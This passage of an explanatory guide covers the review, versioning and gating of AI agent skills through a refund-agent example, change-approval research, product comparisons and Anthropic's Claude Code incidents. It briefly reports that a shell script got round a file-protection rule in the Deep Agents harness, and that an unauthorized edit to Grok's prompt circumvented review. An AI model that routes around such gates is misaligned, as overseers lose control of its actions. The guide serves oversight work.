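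Software can check much of the record before a person opens it. It can confirm that 91ab is the version now in use, that the tests ran on 4c7e, and that the folder contains no call to an undeclared tool. If a check fails, the reviser should correct the record before anyone reviews it.

### From the record to a decision

The payments manager can approve version 8 for all orders, limit it to a trial, or reject it. A sensible first step is to check where the declared and computed entries disagree. Under the new text, the agent should use the exchange-rate tool only when two currencies differ, but it used the tool on three dollar orders.

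The test results rule out general approval. All five broken orders were in dollars, as are 98% of live refunds, so version 8 would get more live refunds wrong than version 7 does.

Rejection would be reasonable if the reviser could repair the text quickly, and it could start from the three unneeded calls. The shop should still keep the rejected text and its results. The repaired text would get its own record, with version 8 as its parent even though version 8 never went live.

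The shop could also run a trial, because the failures divide by currency. It could use version 8 for foreign-currency orders and keep version 7 for dollar orders. An ordinary program should choose the version from the payment data, since the agent confuses currencies. Version 7 gets all of the roughly 400 foreign-currency orders each month wrong. Version 8 would get about 240 right and 160 wrong, so an employee would have to check each amount before the shop sent the money.

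The manager chooses the trial and enters these conditions:

- Version 8 handles foreign-currency orders only, under folder hash 4c7e.
- The finance director first decides which day's exchange rate applies.
- An employee approves every payment.
- The trial ends after 100 orders, which should take about a week.

The trial will produce corrected amounts that the shop can turn into new test orders. It can't show whether version 8 is safe for dollar orders, because it won't include any. General approval would need a repaired skill and a much larger test on dollar orders.

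None of this helps if the agent can still load version 8 for a dollar order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leave the action possible, from an effective gate, which enforces the decision. The shop can test its gate by rejecting a harmless revision and then trying to load it by every available route.

A gate may cover only some of the ways an agent can change a file. Xia and colleagues tested Deep Agents, an open-source harness, with a rule against writing to a protected file. The rule blocked the built-in file tool, but a script run through the shell still changed the file. They then required approval for each shell command. Rejecting the command that would change the file left it intact, and approving a different command still produced the report the task required.

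### How deep the review should go

Version 8 deserves this much attention because, unlike most revisions, it moves money and contacts a new company. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a software-delivery research program, lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers less time for the changes that need concentration. It recommends flagging high-risk changes early.

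The version record can supply the flags. One possible scheme has four levels:

| Change | Who reviews it | What must run first | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Another member of the team, for a random sample | Short regression suite | As usual |
| Changed procedure | Someone who knows the task and didn't write the edit | Full suite, with results for each group of cases | A small share of runs first |
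| New permission | The same person, plus the owner of the money, data or system affected | Full suite and permission trials | Restricted trial |
| Emergency fix | One authorized person, immediately | The failing case and a few ordinary ones | At once, with the full review within two days |

"Wording only" is the level most open to abuse, because it depends on the writer's judgment. Software should be able to raise a revision's level but never lower it. A changed script, a new tool call or an edited description would automatically raise the level. Even revisions at the lowest level need tests, since an edit that looks stylistic can do harm, as Anthropic's word-limit line did.

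Cost can also trigger a closer review. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) gives the example of an automatic check that blocks any change raising computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The shop could set a similar limit on tokens per refund.

People tend to use an emergency level for changes that aren't emergencies. DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. For skills, the most common emergency fix should be a rollback, which needs little reading because someone has already reviewed the old text. The reviewer still has to check that the old version works with the current tools and permission settings.

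### Whether approval boards help

Many companies send important changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote them. The best-known evidence against such boards comes from DORA, now part of Google Cloud. For its 2019 report, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software delivery. It sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed.

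Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Their data instead supported the explanation that extra approvals slow releases, so each release contains more changes and is riskier. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

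The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. Two of the four measures concern speed, so a board that delays changes pushes a team toward the lowest group even if it prevents some failures. The finding on failure rates is more relevant, but the lack of a detectable benefit in a survey doesn't prove that there is none.

The survey's method also limits what it can show. DORA recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so respondents probably knew and liked the practices DORA favors. The report's 3% margin of error assumes a random sample, which this was not. Respondents described their own organizations, and the statistical model rests on correlations. The report points out that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so cause may also run the other way.

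Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, from firms' own change records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, and the main figures come from 23 firms. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes and 1.5% for emergency changes.

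The boards may have been useful despite these figures. Major changes are more complex, nobody knows how many would have failed without a board, and teams may improve a weak proposal because they expect questions about it. But a board that never rejects anything offers little evidence that it is checking proposals. The low rate for emergency changes may also be misleading, since staff might not open a new incident when an emergency fix fails to end the old one.

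The same review provides most of the evidence for the opposing view. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents from changes. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the approach DORA studies, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small for a definite conclusion. Like DORA, the FCA found that smaller, more frequent releases went with fewer failures.

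Neither source supports letting writers approve their own changes. DORA accepts that no individual should control a change from beginning to end, and proposes review by a colleague instead of a board. The system would record who wrote each change and log each approval from a signed-in account. Peer review works less well when one agent reviews the work of another built on the same model, since both may make the same mistake. It can also fail when the people who bear the consequences of an error are outside the team. The shop's support staff want fewer complaints about euro refunds, but the payments manager has to account for the money.

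For skills, this suggests calling in one independent reviewer with the relevant knowledge when the record shows a new permission or an effect on another department. A weekly board would add delay and probably know less about the edit. DORA would keep boards for coordination and for business decisions that need senior approval, and the choice between exchange rates is one such decision.

### What current products record

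Most products supply only part of the record an operator needs to review revisions this way. In October 2026, Xia and colleagues compared eight agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes Agent, on nine responsibilities. They found 57 of the 72 combinations of product and responsibility fully documented, some only under particular settings. Of the 15 that were partial or missing, 14 concerned recording runs, checking how skills were used, or revising skills in response.

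The most serious gap for an investigator is that the event logs of Claude Code and Codex identify the skill used in a run but not its revision. Copilot CLI keeps the text of the loaded skill, so an operator can compare it with stored versions. One author made all the ratings, mostly from public documentation, so some features rated as missing may just be undocumented.

Xia and colleagues also ran Hermes Agent's approval process. Hermes kept proposed changes in a separate store, and rejecting one left the current skill unchanged. But when a proposal replaced a whole skill, the preview failed in the same way for valid and malformed text. Approving the valid text still installed it, so a person could approve a skill without seeing it in the preview. Hermes then logged the hashes from before and after the change but didn't link them to the proposal or the approval.

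Commercial registries preserve versions more reliably, but they record little about why a version exists. In Google Cloud's Agent Registry, nobody can alter a saved revision, and the history table lists its identifier, creation time and state. A new revision becomes active as soon as someone uploads it, so any approval has to come before the upload. Deleting a revision also removes its files and metadata history. Google Cloud typically lets only administrators do this, but operators should still keep a separate copy.

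Mistral, a French AI company, added a registry of prompts and skills to its Studio product in July 2026. According to Mistral's *Version control for prompts & skills in Studio*, each version is immutable, each asset has a named owner, and a log records who made every change and when. Studio can also trace a live output back to the version that produced it and to the usage that prompted the last change. The link to usage is close to a field that records the source of feedback.

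Workato, which sells business automation software, records the author, time and type of change whenever someone saves a skill. According to Workato's *Skill version management*, it also automatically adds an entry to the skill's history when a connected application changes its schema, for example by adding a field to a customer record. Users can give the reason for a revision in an optional comment.

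An operator can store the files in any of these registries and keep predictions, regressions and permission changes in a separate record, linked to the files by the registry's identifier and a folder hash.

### When agents run the review

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents decide on changes to skills, by default without human involvement. Any change that creates, repairs or merges skills starts as a candidate. The agents save a snapshot, list the differences in a structured form and review them before releasing the new version. They look in particular for changes to interfaces, dependencies and tests that could break existing uses. Users can inspect the records, step in at any stage and overrule the agents.

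This addresses the speed problem, because agents can review hundreds of edits a day, but it is unclear whether they would stop a bad one. Huang and colleagues gave the system 125 documents, scripts, run logs and other sources. It produced 99 candidate skills, all of which went into the repository. The sources may have been good enough to justify that, but without any rejected candidates, the evaluation can't show that the review works. The other test followed one skill from creation to retirement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the skills help agents in later tasks.

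A team considering automatic review could plant faulty revisions among real ones and count how many of the planted revisions the reviewing agents reject. It could run the same test on its human reviewers.

### Linking a changed result to the edit

Reviewers have to connect evidence from several places. If an order passes under version 7 and fails under version 8, the reviewer needs the changed text, both run logs and both outputs. *SKILLLENS* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows these side by side.

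A developer picks two versions tested on the same cases. SkillLens lists which cases went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, or stayed the same, and it warns if the test conditions were too different for a fair comparison. It then groups the cases by which skills the agent called and in what order. The developer can open a case to see the edit, the steps of each run and the two results. If the shop used it, the payments manager could select the five broken dollar orders and see that the agent had made an exchange-rate call in three.

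Each piece of evidence has a label: "recorded" if the software captured it during the run, "derived" if SkillLens reconstructed it from recorded events, "suggested" if a language model wrote it, and "unavailable" if nobody kept it. The developer can edit or reject the model's suggested explanation before testing a repair on a sample of cases, on all of them, or on repeated runs. The developer then accepts the repair, rejects it, or "challenges" it, which records that the evidence isn't yet sufficient. Later entries never overwrite these decisions.

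Yan and colleagues tested SkillLens with 20 people who had experience with agents or similar debugging work. Everyone received eight versions of a web-search skill with results on 100 questions, and had 40 minutes to investigate a change, revise the skill, run it and decide whether to keep the revision. Half used SkillLens, and the others had the same material in tables and raw files, along with a chat assistant.

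| Measure | SkillLens | Tables and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time of those who finished | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Top score for quality of evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 70 | 47.25 |
| Highly confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

SkillLens was easier to use and possibly faster, but its users didn't finish more often or produce clearly better evidence. The last row is a reason for caution because SkillLens users were far more confident in their explanations, even though independent scorers rated the two groups' evidence almost equally. A well-organized display may therefore increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

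The most promising result was that, after a successful rerun, SkillLens users checked whether the repair had helped or harmed other cases before they kept it. Several people in the other group kept a repair because it fixed the case they had been studying, while a wider pattern of errors remained. This observation comes from a few participants, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that the final skills were better. Participants also chose which change to investigate, so some had harder tasks than others.

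### From a wrong refund to every affected run

The records serve a different purpose once a revision has caused harm. Imagine that the payments manager had looked only at the total of 87 and released version 8 for every order. Three days later, a customer who paid $80 complains of getting back $73.60. The shop could investigate as follows:

1. **Confirm the harm.** The payment company's records show a refund of $73.60.
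2. **Find the run.** The order number leads to a run log with folder hash 4c7e. The agent called the exchange-rate tool on a dollar order, apparently because the order notes mentioned a price in euros, and sent the converted figure.
3. **Limit the damage.** The shop restores version 7 and removes the exchange-rate company from the list of permitted hosts. It also ends any session that has already loaded version 8, since the old text would stay in the model's context after the rollback. Nobody deletes the logs.
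4. **Read the version record.** The hash leads to R-0008, which lists five broken dollar orders and a rollback condition. The shop therefore had the warning before release, and nobody was comparing refunds with order totals afterward.
5. **Ask what the approver saw.** The audit trail names the payments manager and gives the time of approval. If the approval screen displayed only the total, changing the screen will do more good than blaming the manager.
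6. **Test the cause.** An employee runs the same order several times through each version, with the same model, harness and tools. If version 7 keeps getting it right and version 8 often gets it wrong, the revision is the likely cause.
7. **Find the other customers.** The shop compares the refund with the order total for every dollar order that version 8 handled.

In the last step, searching by version and result finds every affected customer, including those whose refunds failed for a reason nobody has yet identified. An investigator who has just found a needless exchange-rate call might search for more of them instead, but only three of the five broken dollar orders in the tests included such a call. If version 8 handled 2,000 dollar refunds in three days and failed at the tested rate, about 125 customers got the wrong amount, and a search for exchange-rate calls would miss about 50 of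 them.

The shop should also look for other copies of the faulty text. It can use parent pointers to find any later version based on version 8, and file hashes to find identical copies of SKILL.md elsewhere in the company.

Searching by loaded skill can miss some runs, because a skill's description can influence the agent even if it never opens the skill. Xia and colleagues propose keeping a "runtime skill bill of materials" for each run, which would list the skills the agent was offered, selected, used or denied, with exact versions and the related permission decisions. No product they examined is known to keep the complete list. They also caution that such a list would identify the skills involved in a result but not which one caused it, so the repeated runs in step 6 would still be necessary.

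### Three separate changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code in spring 2026 was harder than the refund case, because users' complaints had three separate causes. Anthropic gives these details:

| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | Live in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
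| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned to an idle session | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it again on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | Less wordy answers | One evaluation fell by 3% | 16 to 20 April |

The first two changes were live at the same time for 12 days. Someone who restored the higher reasoning effort during that period would still have seen Claude forget why it had made an edit, and might have concluded that the effort setting was harmless. When changes overlap, an investigator has to list every change that was live in an affected session before testing any of them.

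The first change was more a misjudgment than a failure of testing. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided the tradeoff was worthwhile, but users disagreed. A version record would have contained correct measurements and a wrong assumption about what users valued, so the stated reason for a revision needs checking against later feedback.

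Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug in the second change, as did unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, a condition few tests would reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude's reasoning was displayed, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

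A test record listing the exact build and every active experiment would have helped reviewers see here that the tested software differed from what customers were running. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public build.

Reviewers may also have seen too little of the surrounding code. Anthropic later gave its automatic reviewer the faulty change and the other repositories needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a single case, tested after the bug was known, but it suggests that reviewers should get the files that interact with an edit as well as the edit itself.

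Anthropic's account includes much of what a version record should contain, such as the purpose of each change, its dates, the models affected and the releases that contained the fixes. The company had difficulty connecting complaints to changes. It began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. It credits users who sent reports through the /feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. Anthropic now plans to test every system prompt change on each model, measure the effect of individual lines, and release riskier changes gradually. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

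Anthropic intended all three changes, but in May 2025 someone changed the live prompt for xAI's Grok chatbot without authorization. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that the edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The statement also says that whoever made the edit circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promising further checks. Publication lets outsiders notice an edit after it goes live, but to block an unapproved edit beforehand, the program that installs prompts has to reject any text whose hash has no matching approval.
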